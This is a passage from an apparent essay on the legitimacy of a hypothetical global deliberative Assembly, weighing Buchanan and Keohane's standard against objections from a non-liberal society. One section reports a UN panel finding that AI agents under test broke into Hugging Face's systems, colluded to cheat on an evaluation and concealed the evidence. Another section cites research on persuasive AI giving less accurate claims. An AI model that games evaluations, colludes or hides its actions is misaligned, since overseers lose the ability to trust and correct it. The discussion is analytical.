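Publishing documents does not achieve much by itself. Buchanan and Keohane say that information serves even narrow accountability only if people can get it at reasonable cost, someone has compiled and interpreted it, it reaches those entitled to judge, and they care enough to use it. For example, the Assembly could post ten million pages of untranslated transcripts without making Kazanistan's jurists any better informed.

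Broad transparency goes further, making information available to people whom the institution has not recognised as its judges. A campaign group might use figures that the Assembly compiled for its auditors to argue that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Buchanan and Keohane also expect officials to justify their more controversial decisions in public, early enough for critics to respond. They suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure of domestic administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before it decides. The Assembly could do the same before ruling on an asteroid mine, and take comments from anyone. Kazanistan's engineers could then make their case without their government joining anything.

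The political scientist David Stasavage, whom Buchanan and Keohane cite, points out that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes talks more likely to fail. A delegate from Kazanistan might privately accept a share of distant resources that he would have to denounce in public. Buchanan and Keohane therefore ask only for a strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency. They argue that better public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, but citizens have no democratic remedy for secret decisions by officials who do not answer to them. This argument is persuasive for rulings and findings, but bargaining over shares might reasonably happen in private if the parties had to publish and defend the result.

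### Why secrecy counts against an institution

Buchanan and Keohane borrow an argument from the economics of used cars. If a seller will not let an independent mechanic examine a car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it. Likewise, outsiders may struggle to discover whether an institution is breaking its own rules, but they can easily see that it keeps refusing to release the relevant records. This refusal creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate, even if nobody has proved a specific abuse.

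A refusal to release information is stronger evidence that a global body is badly run when well-run bodies rarely refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all global bodies are badly run, and that badly run bodies refuse six in ten requests for information while well-run bodies refuse one in ten. Out of 100 requests spread evenly among them, badly run bodies refuse 30 and well-run bodies refuse 5, so a refusal has an 86 per cent chance of coming from a badly run body. But if well-run bodies have good reasons to refuse four in ten requests, they refuse 20, and the chance falls to 60 per cent.

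The Assembly would have some good reasons for secrecy, since files showing how it detected breaches of the pause would also show how to evade detection. To keep this from becoming a cover for dishonest secrecy, it could let inspectors from several countries, including Kazanistan, read those files in confidence.

Outsiders also know things that officials do not. Buchanan and Keohane describe a network of external epistemic actors, meaning people and organisations outside the institution that gather, check and spread information about it. One group might have satellite images of a founding member's mine, another that member's customs records, and a third the skill to combine them. Officials cannot predict when somebody will combine the evidence, which gives them a reason to behave well. The critics' interests must not be too close to the institution's own. The Assembly could not guarantee this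 by itself, so its legitimacy would depend partly on the society around it.

Buchanan and Keohane leave monitoring mostly to civil society and sanctions mostly to national legislatures. This arrangement serves Norwegians better than it serves Kazanistan's people. Norway's parliament could withhold money from an Assembly that showed favouritism. Critics in Kazanistan could supply evidence of the favouritism, but they would have to persuade another country's parliament to act on it.

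### Goals that anyone may challenge

For most institutions, keeping goals open to challenge is a refinement. The WTO's critics may want it to do more for poor countries, but they know roughly what a trade body is for. The Assembly's purpose is to find out which goals are worth pursuing, so if it placed its own goal beyond discussion, it would leave unexamined an assumption on which the rest of its inquiry depends.

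Kazanistan's deepest objection, that ultimate values are not open to revision, challenges that assumption. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, officials cannot dismiss this as a refusal to engage, because people who would live with the results are questioning the institution's goals. The Assembly must publicly justify to them why it is holding the inquiry at all.

It must also be possible for the challenge to succeed. The treaty would need a procedure by which the members, if persuaded, could abandon the inquiry into the purpose of life and keep only the pause, or confine the deliberation to matters such as dividing resources. If no argument could lead to such a decision, the consultation would be for show. But an Assembly that heard Kazanistan out, gave its reasons and carried on would not have wronged it in this respect.

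A state can make such a challenge without joining. If a seminary in Kazanistan published a critique of the Assembly's assumptions every year, it would fully qualify as an external epistemic actor, and it would add to the Assembly's legitimacy even if it did not want to.

This part of the standard gives the access rule only limited support, because it places the duty to make information available on the institution. The Assembly would have to publish in the languages people speak in Kazanistan and accept what they sent, but if their government blocked the website, the government would be at fault. Buchanan and Keohane also say that, at present at least, legitimacy does not require everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution. A defender of the access rule can rightly say that people who never see the findings cannot criticise them, but this does not by itself establish a right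 to overrule their government.

### Critics from closed societies

Buchanan and Keohane have in mind fields such as human rights and the environment, which have many independent organisations. Their account works less well where such organisations are scarce. Kazanistan's government hears dissent, but through recognised groups, which may hesitate to embarrass it abroad. In a harsher state, there may be nobody free to speak. The views of people in such countries would reach the Assembly through rulers they cannot remove or foreigners they did not choose.

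In the doctoral thesis *Globalisation, Legitimacy and Public Deliberation*, Afnan argues that individuals should have a way into global deliberation because whoever controls a state also controls its access to most formal international discussion, even if the state ignores its citizens' views. Afnan takes from the philosopher Nancy Fraser a distinction between weak publics, which only form opinions, and strong publics, which also have access to the people in power. Anyone can criticise the UN online, but hardly any procedure obliges a global body to answer. The European Union does have such a procedure for its own institutions. If a million people from at least seven member states sign a petition on a matter within the EU's powers, their representatives get a hearing, and the institutions must consider legislating or explain why they will not.

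The Assembly could copy this, but a million signatures are hard to collect in a country where signing is dangerous. A lottery requires less of people. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and worked with local organisations to recruit members nearby. The 100 people they chose deliberated online about the climate and sent a declaration to that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow. Independent researchers led by Nicole Curato evaluated the process, as Buchanan and Keohane would want. But nothing obliged the governments in Glasgow to respond, so in Fraser's terms the Global Assembly was closer to a weak public than a strong one.

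Lotteries can also leave small peoples out. In an assembly of 100 drawn from the world's roughly eight billion people, each member would represent about 80 million. If Kazanistan had ten million inhabitants, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of getting a member. With 1,000 seats it would probably get at least one, though a single participant could hardly speak for the whole society.

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose representing discourses instead of persons. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of the world, such as market liberalism or sustainable development, and each relevant one would be represented regardless of how many adherents it had. This would suit Kazanistan much better than a lottery or a worldwide vote, neither of which would guarantee its doctrine a hearing. Afnan accepts some representation of this kind but says it is not enough.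 One difficulty is that somebody must decide who speaks for a discourse. Kazanistan's official scholars and its dissenting believers may both claim to state what Islam teaches about the ends of life. The Assembly would do better to hear from both, and also to use a lottery to reach people neither side would have picked.

### What the UN has built for AI

The UN has recently created two bodies that face some of these problems on a smaller scale. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, established one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society and must report every year on AI's risks and benefits, Minkara writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International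 Scientific Panel*, they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates to serve in a personal capacity, but the United States objected to the panel's creation and requested a recorded vote on the appointments.

The United Nations recorded 117 states in favour of the panel, Paraguay and the United States against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members took no recorded position. The panel therefore has broad support, but not from the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

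States negotiating the UN's AI panel disagreed about whom it should answer to. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more in nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, whose author had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The comparable panels on climate change and biodiversity let governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, and a plenary of all member states controls their rules of procedure. The resolution on the AI panel did not specify how its procedures would be settled. Four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, although keeping those companies at a distance was one of the few aims governments widely agreed on.

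There is a good case for keeping governments out of questions of fact, such as what AI systems can do, because they have reasons to soften unwelcome findings. The case is much weaker for questions of value, on which the panel's 40 experts have no special standing. The panel has already come close to such questions. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven subjects, including human rights and democracy, as well as "cultural and individual flourishing" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). If the long reflection grew out of a body like this one, Kazanistan would have no formal way to question the experts' idea of flourishing.

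The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with an equal seat for every government. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*.

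Governments alone would have ranked the priorities differently, which supports Afnan's case for hearing from others. But the governments' ranking may simply reflect how many of them are poor. The people who sent submissions chose to do so and may come disproportionately from countries with many well-funded organisations, so outside critics can be as unrepresentative as the officials they criticise.

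Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue led to little immediately beyond a general call for inclusive and beneficial governance. At a summit in Geneva that week, the UN also launched an AI commission that included heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but no members from civil society or academia. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an open letter objecting to their absence. One signatory, the child safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

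Judged by the three elements of accountability, these bodies produce a good deal of information but face hardly any sanctions. Governments can criticise the panel's findings, and can presumably choose other experts when the present terms end in February 2029. This may be adequate for bodies that only advise and discuss. They would need to be more accountable if they gained power over states, and some governments want to move in that direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI must remain under human control. They also indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, but they cannot decide for the other 171 countries whom that body should answer to.

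The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal require more for legitimacy than Buchanan and Keohane do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they argue that discussions of AI governance focus too much on good outcomes, that legitimacy also requires at least a democratic minimum in how people make decisions, and that much existing global AI governance lacks it. Buchanan and Keohane would reply that institutions can promote democratic values even where global democracy is impossible. Institutions that share information openly, for example, make it harder to ignore anyone's interests and treat people as capable of judging reasons. This only partly answers Erman and Furendal, because people in Kazanistan who could read and criticise everything the Assembly did would still be unable to vote anybody out.

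### Reasoning that outsiders cannot check

Buchanan and Keohane assume that an institution's officials know more about it than outsiders do, and that the remedy is to make them share what they know. If AI systems did much of the Assembly's reasoning, the officials might not understand that reasoning either. They could then share everything they know with outside critics, and still nobody would be able to examine the reasoning.

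The UN panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, gives some reason to worry about this. It concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found that the agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation, a goal their developers never assigned, and went to great lengths to conceal the evidence. dpa-AFX reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period it describes. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel also expects agents to become harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do.

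This was a test of hacking, and it does not show that AI systems would deceive people about moral philosophy. Keeping complete records also helped, since investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. But reading those 70,000 messages at one a minute would take a person about 29 forty-hour weeks, and a deliberation lasting decades would produce far more. Critics would need AI systems to help them read it all. If most critics used the same few systems, they would tend to overlook the same things, and much of the diversity that makes officials uncertain about what critics know would be only apparent.

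People can check an AI system's argument about digital minds by examining its premises and steps, without knowing anything about the system's motives. But if the system summarizes a million people's submissions, readers have to trust the summary or repeat the work. The Assembly could therefore admit AI arguments freely and treat AI summaries with more suspicion, checking samples by hand and having rival developers' systems repeat the analysis. Letting a system decide which objections deserve an answer would be worse than letting it summarize submissions. Erman and Furendal conclude that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would damage political legitimacy, and deciding whom to hear looks like one of them.

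Persuasion creates a different problem, because someone can examine an argument and still be moved by something other than its merits. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models and measured how their attitudes changed. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

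Changing an opinion about British politics after one conversation is far from losing one's faith, so this result doesn't show that AI could convert Kazanistan. But it does show that attitudes can shift most when people receive worse information, and Buchanan and Keohane's standard relies on critics to improve that information. If Kazanistan's delegates changed their minds after years of talking to the Assembly's AI systems, their compatriots could reasonably distrust how they were persuaded. The Assembly would have to publish those conversations, including the instructions given to the systems, and let Kazanistan bring systems it chooses to argue the other side. Kazanistan's government might still prefer to keep its delegates at home.

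### Disagreement and ignorance

Karlsson Schaffer objects that more information is often the wrong remedy. In his view, Buchanan and Keohane repeatedly describe political conflict as a lack of knowledge so that they can offer openness and deliberation as the solution. They expect institutions to meet higher standards as people become clearer about human rights, but he thinks the problem is that people disagree about human rights even when they understand them clearly. He makes a similar point about comparative benefit, using the example of a body that prevents irregular migration. It might benefit governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants, and data about its effects would not settle whose benefit should count.

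He adds that deliberation about who may hold an institution to account needs its own rules about who may take part and who decides, so the original dispute arises again over those rules. He also describes accountability as an adversarial relation in which one side can punish the other if it is dissatisfied with the other's explanation. However good the discussion is, somebody eventually has to make a decision that binds people who still disagree.

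Buchanan and Keohane treat disagreement and uncertainty as separate problems. People disagree about what justice requires, and they are uncertain how to divide responsibility for it between states and global bodies, partly because those bodies are so new. Buchanan and Keohane also count sanctions as one of the three elements of accountability.

Openness is useful even when it produces no agreement. An opposition party seldom loses an election because voters lacked a fact that would have changed their votes. But after losing, it uses public records and the government's stated reasons to expose failures, win allies and try again. Similarly, Kazanistan could lose a ruling on the asteroid mine, show two years later that the Assembly had treated a founding member differently, and get the rule changed. Access to information makes losing more tolerable because the loser can keep contesting the decision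 peacefully.

This reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. It does not establish who should win, and the dispute about who decides can still return at the next level. A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's could settle that dispute for rulings on the pause, but not for the purpose of life, on which the parties would share no aim.

The objection also applies more strongly to the long reflection than to Buchanan and Keohane. MacAskill, arguing from past moral error, treats much moral disagreement as ignorance that more thought could cure. Some of it may be, but if the Assembly attributed the dissent of Kazanistan's believers to too little reflection, it would make the same error that Karlsson Schaffer accuses Buchanan and Keohane of making. Ord at least allows, in his account of conciliation, that some disputes will remain after all the arguments have been made. An Assembly that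 took this seriously would publish with each finding who still rejected it and why, and would treat those objections as matters for bargaining.

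## Whether non-liberal peoples could accept the standard

Even if the Assembly published every dissent from its findings, Kazanistan could still raise a more basic complaint that liberal societies wrote the test by which everyone judges the Assembly. Buchanan and Keohane wanted the Complex Standard to be public, so that people with very different moral views could use it. Yet they describe the people they want to help as "citizens committed to democratic principles", and most of Kazanistan's citizens are not committed to those principles.

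### The parochialism objection

A standard is parochial if it passes off the values of one culture as everybody's. Against the Complex Standard, the objection runs:

1. A standard of legitimacy gives an institution authority over a people only if someone can justify the standard to that people.
2. The Complex Standard relies on human rights, the consent of democracies and open criticism.
3. Some peoples reject these.
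4. So an institution that meets the Complex Standard does not thereby gain authority over those peoples.

The conclusion does not follow yet, because people sometimes reject standards that others could justify to them. Much depends on what justification requires. If a people must actually accept the standard, any government could escape its authority by refusing, and tyrants would regain the veto that Buchanan and Keohane took from them. If the standard only has to be correct, regardless of what anyone believes, nobody owes Kazanistan an argument. It seems better to ask whether a people could accept the standard for reasons they already hold, so that someone could argue for it without first converting them.

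Whether a government accepts a standard is a different question from whether the standard is acceptable to its people. Kazanistan's government might refuse to let auditors see how it spent the Assembly's money, although its own religious law requires honest accounts from anyone who looks after common property. Auditing would then be acceptable to Kazanistan even though the government did not accept it. The government might also sign the access rule because it needed foreign computer chips, even though nothing in its people's beliefs supported the rule.

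In *Parochialism and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2011), the legal philosopher John Tasioulas separates two easily confused worries. One comes from scepticism about ethics, which holds that if no moral claim is objectively true, international rules can only express somebody's preferences. Tasioulas finds this version more radical but less promising. It would also suit Kazanistan badly, because the country's scholars believe that God has revealed moral truths, and a consistent sceptic could not agree with them that imposing foreign values is wrong.

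The other worry comes from pluralism, the doctrine that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that there is often no single correct way to rank them. On this view, a society that ranks religious community above individual choice may be acting permissibly. A global rule that imposed the opposite ranking would then be parochial, even though individual choice is valuable. Tasioulas thinks this significantly limits the legitimacy of international law but leaves plenty of room for a robust legal order.

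Kazanistan might not want to defend itself this way, since its believers think their way of life is right, not just one of several permissible ones. But the Assembly's founders could be pluralists, which would give them their own reason to hold back where societies can reasonably rank values differently, though starving people to enforce a rule is not such a case.

Even a theory that makes room for countries like Kazanistan can be parochial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* makes this criticism of Rawls, who counts only liberal societies as fully reasonable and draws his idea of reasonableness from liberal democratic culture.

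### The criteria seen from Kazanistan

Kazanistan could accept much of the Complex Standard for reasons drawn from its own tradition. Institutional integrity rules out an Assembly that ignores its own treaty. A jurist would readily see why, since Islamic law requires the trustee of a charitable endowment to follow the founder's terms. The right to subsistence has a counterpart in the duty to give alms. Jurists also have a developed concept of the public interest, so the idea that an institution should show what good it does would not be foreign to them.

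Non-liberal governments have accepted some of the standard in writing. In 1990 the foreign ministers of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam. It affirms the right to life, forbids enslavement and recognises a right to a decent living, which covers most of the short list of rights that Buchanan and Keohane rely on. But it makes all its rights subject to Islamic law and allows people to express opinions only in ways that do not contradict that law.

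That restriction shows where Kazanistan would object to open criticism. As an outsider itself, Kazanistan has good reason to want outsiders to be able to criticise the Assembly. Its people could also dispute the aims of a trade body without touching the official faith. But the Assembly aims to find out what ultimately matters, and a newspaper that discussed this aim would soon be discussing whether the official answer is right. Kazanistan could accept a right to challenge the Assembly's values while denying its own residents a right to challenge the state's. This arrangement is uncomfortable, but the Complex Standard does not clearly rule it out, because the standard's demands for openness apply to the Assembly.

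Kazanistan would find it much harder to accept the privileged consent of democracies, under which its own refusal does not count. Lister's review of Buchanan's collected essays, *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough* (2011), gives Kazanistan a useful argument. Buchanan suggests that there may be a human right to democracy because democracy most reliably protects the interests that a decent life requires. Lister asks why it is not enough for a state to protect those interests by other means. China has raised huge numbers of people out of poverty without being a democracy, while India, a democracy, has avoided mass famine since independence but has always had large populations who were short of food. Lister concludes that a state that does so could rightly call the demand for democracy parochial.

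He is writing about what states owe their own citizens, but the argument also applies to consent. If Kazanistan's government cannot show that it speaks for its people, independent observers at its consultations and a published record of objections could supply some of the evidence. The standard could then count the consent of every state that respects basic rights and can show that its people agree, while still excluding tyrannies.

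Kazanistan might also ask which democracies pass the test. Lister remarks that if Buchanan's proposed institution for authorising wars excluded every state with a recent record of serious human rights violations, it would exclude nearly all the states likely to use it, including the United States.

The objection therefore succeeds against some parts of the standard and fails against others. This is probably not fatal, because an institution can probably have authority over some of what it does without having authority over all of it. Lister thinks it is a mistake to look for a single account of the legitimacy of all international law, because consent may be essential in one area and irrelevant in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tasioulas similarly uses Raz's service conception to argue that international law may have authority in some areas but not others, and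 over some states but not others. The Assembly could have authority over Kazanistan on the pause, which it can defend with reasons Kazanistan shares, but not on access.

The encyclopedia notes a drawback of dividing authority like this, which is that powerful states could use it to claim exemptions. The United States, for example, could argue that the ordinary rules on the use of force do not bind it because it would use its strength to promote justice. A state that expected to win the race for resources in space could claim a similar exemption from the pause. Kazanistan's claim is better because it appeals to what the Assembly can justify to Kazanistan's people, while the powerful state appeals to its own good intentions.

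### The vote of 1948

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known case of societies with different moral outlooks agreeing on a text. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the drafting commission, whose members included the Chinese diplomat Peng Chun Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain took part in a parallel inquiry by UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and reported that its participants could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

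On 10 December 1948, the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none. Two of the 58 member states did not vote, and eight abstained for different reasons. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion and to equal rights in marriage. South Africa was building apartheid, which conflicted with the declaration's commitment to racial equality. The Soviet Union and five other communist states objected, among other things, that the text did too little to condemn fascism and protect state sovereignty.

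If a justification had to win everyone's actual acceptance, South Africa's abstention on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would count as much as Saudi Arabia's. The two differ if we ask instead what each people could accept for its own reasons. South Africa's black majority had no say in the abstention and had the most to gain from the declaration. The Saudi objection came from a religious doctrine that many people sincerely held, though other Muslims disputed it. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the freedom to change religion by quoting the Qur'an. But he was an Ahmadi, so a Saudi scholar could have denied that he spoke for Islam at all. Pakistan's constitution has classed Ahmadis as non-Muslim since 1974. It can be unclear which reasons a people already holds, and governments have an interest in the answer.

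States also gave up fairly little by agreeing to the 1948 declaration, because it did not legally bind anyone. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. When states negotiated a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, they replaced the reference to changing one's religion with a freedom "to have or to adopt" one. Saudi Arabia has never ratified the covenant.

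Buchanan (2017), in *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse*, thinks the founders of the human rights system were wise to seek agreement on norms without first agreeing on their grounds. He values human rights law as a common language that lets people appeal to shared norms without settling their whole moral outlook. It can do this partly because it takes "the most fundamental moral issues off the table, at least provisionally". *Legal and Moral Pluralism*, an article on European human rights law, draws on recent philosophy to argue similarly that people can endorse human rights from several moralities, including collectivistic ones.

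The Assembly could use this method to agree on the pause, which believers and atheists can support for unrelated reasons, and on how to divide resources among worldviews. But the method cannot produce an agreed view of the purpose of life, because in that case the parties are trying to agree on the grounds themselves. A long reflection would reopen exactly the issues that human rights law has managed to set aside.

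Buchanan notes that the Chinese government officially regards the norms of human rights law as improper limits on sovereignty, and that many governments, and apparently many individuals, reject its prohibitions of gender and religious discrimination. He thinks these critics are owed a moral justification for the human rights system, because people exercise power through it, but that the justification may have more than one foundation.

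Buchanan's own justification would be difficult for Kazanistan. He argues that human rights law should protect people's equal status as well as their chance of a decent life. Switzerland long denied women equal political rights, yet Swiss women appear to have been able to live decent lives, so he concludes that the wrong was treating them as inferior. Kazanistan, which reserves its highest offices for Muslims, could give everyone a decent life and still fail on equal status. But Buchanan requires only states, not the Assembly, to promote human rights, so the Assembly could be legitimate without reforming Kazanistan.

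### Convergence on a standard

Buchanan also replies to the charge of parochialism by arguing that international institutions can pool what people from many cultures know, and so correct errors that each culture would make alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tasioulas doubts that knowing better gives an institution authority over what others do, as opposed to what they should believe. The Encyclopedia adds that the quality of decisions also depends on the people who make them. One study found that judges of the International Court of Justice side with the parties in ways that closely match how their home states vote in the UN General Assembly. If delegates to a worldwide deliberation behaved like this, including more cultures would mostly add national loyalties rather than knowledge.

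Buchanan developed the Metacoordination View of legitimacy in *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013). *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (Maffettone and Ulas, 2019) explains and broadly endorses it. The view builds on Buchanan and Keohane's argument that people have to agree on which institution to support before it can coordinate anything for them. Buchanan adds that the main issue is whether *we* should give an institution a certain standing, not whether I should or you should.

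On this view, people work out a standard of legitimacy together through a social practice, and their convergence counts only if the practice is morally defensible. Philosophers can suggest how to conduct it. Maffettone and Ulas think this view affects the criteria in the Complex Standard more than Buchanan allows. He still offers general criteria and says they should vary with an institution's nature and function. They reply that the participants should decide this, and that his criteria are best understood as suggestions that participants may adopt or reject within certain moral limits.

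This makes the standard much less parochial. Kazanistan would no longer be judged by a standard that others had already set. It could propose that the consent of decent peoples should count, or that the Assembly should leave doctrine alone, and the others would have a practical reason to listen, since they want its cooperation. But the parties may not converge. If liberal states insist on open criticism of all values and Kazanistan refuses to allow any, the Assembly has no agreed standard to meet, and the Metacoordination View does not settle whether it is legitimate.

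### Who takes part, and what counts as a reason

Maffettone and Ulas identify two gaps in the view, both serious for Kazanistan. One is that Buchanan does not settle whether governments, all adults, campaign groups, or some mixture of them should take part in working out the standard. Maffettone and Ulas mention that someone might even think the only relevant participant is God, which is close to what Kazanistan's strictest scholars believe about the ends of life. If only governments take part, Kazanistan's rulers speak for its women and its religious minorities. If individuals take part, the process already assumes the cosmopolitan premise that persons matter more than peoples. They cite a compromise from the philosopher Rainer Forst, who treats states as the main participants in arguments about global justice but gives people below the state a right to join in when their government does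 not represent them properly. Kazanistan could perhaps accept this if someone other than its rivals decided when its government was failing to represent its people.

The other gap concerns whether participants must reach agreement through moral reasons alone or may also bargain from self-interest, and whether they need consensus or it is enough that hardly anyone objects. Maffettone and Ulas describe a range of answers. At the more liberal end, Forst would require an inclusive exchange of moral reasons among equals, in which no one claims privileges or projects their own interests onto others. At the more realist end, Bernard Williams holds that those in power owe a justification to everyone under them, but may appeal to history and tradition and need not persuade everybody.

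Whether revelation can count as a reason depends on where the participants stand in this range. Under Forst's rules, a scholar who says "God has commanded it" offers the others nothing they can accept unless they share his faith, so most of what Kazanistan believes about ultimate value would be excluded before the discussion began. Williams's rules would let the scholar explain what the doctrine means in his country's history, but they would also let liberal states appeal to their own traditions. Neither set of rules is neutral, and participants who try to choose between them by discussion need rules for that discussion too. Maffettone and Ulas accept this, and describe philosophers who write about the process as taking part in a further process about how to conduct the first. Karlsson Schaffer found the same regress in disputes over who may hold an institution to account.

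They propose that the way to close these gaps should depend on the political circumstances, within two fixed limits. A legitimate institution must respect basic human rights, and acceptance does not count if the power it is meant to justify coerced people into it. Williams calls the second limit the critical theory principle. It would apply if the Assembly's members cut off Kazanistan's supply of advanced chips until Kazanistan declared the Assembly legitimate. Such pressure might be defensible to protect the pause, but Kazanistan's declaration would not be evidence of the Assembly's legitimacy.

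Urgency is one circumstance that matters to Maffettone and Ulas. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization publicly shamed governments that ignored its recommendations and, from April, warned travellers against affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada. It had no mandate to issue such warnings. Governments largely went along with it, fewer than 1,000 people died, and in 2005 states wrote the emergency powers into the International Health Regulations. Maffettone and Ulas argue that the WHO's action was legitimate even before states granted it these powers, because almost everyone recognised the danger and wanted someone to contain it. They would not infer legitimacy from governments' acquiescence if the WHO had acted this way over poor food hygiene, since people might have gone along out of indifference or suppressed hostility.

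The pause could gain legitimacy as the WHO's measures did if states everywhere recognised that somebody was about to make an irreversible claim. Kazanistan could then cooperate meaningfully without sharing anyone else's philosophy. But Maffettone and Ulas say that this works only where people generally recognise the danger, and they give climate change as a case where political dispute prevents this. They also exclude alarm that an institution has deliberately created to extend its own powers. This exclusion would apply to officials who kept finding new emergencies that required a longer pause. The settlement could hardly gain legitimacy this way, because deciding what to do with distant galaxies is not urgent.

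Before an institution exists, people can often fail to agree without much harm, so its founders should include as many people as possible and aim for consensus, as a constitutional convention does. Once it exists, they should give more weight to the consequences of failing to agree. This suggests that Kazanistan's claim to a say is strongest before anyone signs the Assembly's treaty. If the founders wait to consult Kazanistan until the Assembly is running, they can say that reopening the standard would endanger the pause, and they may be right.

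Suppose that nearly everyone else converges and Kazanistan does not. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that when a significant number of states, with a significant share of the world's population, have developed a common code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to subscribe to it. The duty holds only if wider participation would make those states and the international order more legitimate, for instance by protecting human rights, guarding against invasion or helping states cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, this principle would support a duty to join an established pause. It would not support a duty to join a settlement just because most people had, since it is unclear that universal agreement on one view of the good would make any state more legitimate.

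### Due process as an alternative

It might be easier to agree on fair procedures than on criteria. The philosopher Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, proposes basing international legitimacy largely on due process and formal equality (treating like cases alike). Due process includes impartial review, transparency and fair dealing. Choe compares an American bank, which must obey laws against predatory lending, with the World Bank, which faces no comparable rules when it attaches conditions to a poor country's loan. Under Choe's proposal, the borrowing country would participate meaningfully in the decision, have its interests fairly considered, and get an impartial review.

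Choe criticises Buchanan and Keohane for leaving out any direct requirement of fair dealing or impartiality. Choe also thinks that some of their criteria, such as comparative benefit, describe good governance rather than legitimacy, and that Buchanan and Keohane do not explain how to implement the criteria as a whole. These are fair points, and the first is important for the Assembly. An institution could publish all its records, respect basic rights and keep to its treaty, yet still let a founding member's officials judge the case about Kazanistan's mine if the treaty allowed it.

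Kazanistan should find much of this acceptable. Islamic judges have a long tradition of hearing both parties before they rule, and Kazanistan's own government consults before it decides. A right to a hearing about the mine, before people with no stake in it, does not depend on any particular view about the purpose of life. Choe also asks only for substantial compliance, so an institution does not lose its legitimacy over an isolated lapse as long as there are no egregious violations of human rights.

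But the proposal has moral content that Kazanistan might reject. It includes basic substantive rights as well as procedures, and Choe applies formal equality, the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, more strictly than Rawls did. Rawls allowed decent societies to treat women unequally, whereas Choe doubts that men and women differ in any way that could justify giving them different basic rights. On this view, tolerating a theocratic society does not require deferring to assumptions that contradict well-settled facts. The same reasoning would count against Kazanistan's rule that only Muslims may hold the highest offices. Kazanistan would answer that believers and unbelievers are not alike when the office involves guarding the faith, so it could accept formal equality and still reject Choe's application of it.

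Fair procedure also works best where an impartial judge has facts to establish. Engineers can examine a mine, and a judge with no stake can weigh their findings. It is hard to imagine an impartial judge of whether humanity should fill the galaxy with digital minds, since anyone competent to rule on it has a view of what is valuable. Due process could therefore replace much of the Complex Standard for the pause, but it would support the settlement much less.

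Peters (2013), in *Rethinking the Legitimacy of Global Governance*, raises a wider doubt about starting from liberal standards. He argues that research on the subject has mostly taken Western democracy as a universal model and looked for ways to copy it at the global level. He wants researchers to find out what the people involved regard as legitimate, without assuming that they agree, and to look for overlap. He warns that if founders assume a common standard where there is none, the conflict may stay hidden until the institution is working badly. In a published reply, Daniel Gaus objects that listening to the governed and judging institutions by their views is itself democratic. He seems to be right, but this kind of democracy requires much less than competitive elections do. A government that already hears its people's representatives before deciding could accept that the Assembly should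 do the same.

### What surveys can show

Political scientists have begun to do some of the listening that Peters recommends. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, covering organisations concerned with the economy, security and the climate. The experiment randomly varied what respondents read about an organisation, so that differences in their ratings could be attributed to the description. Both how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed affected whether people considered it legitimate. In both respects, it mattered whether the organisation seemed democratic, expert and fair.

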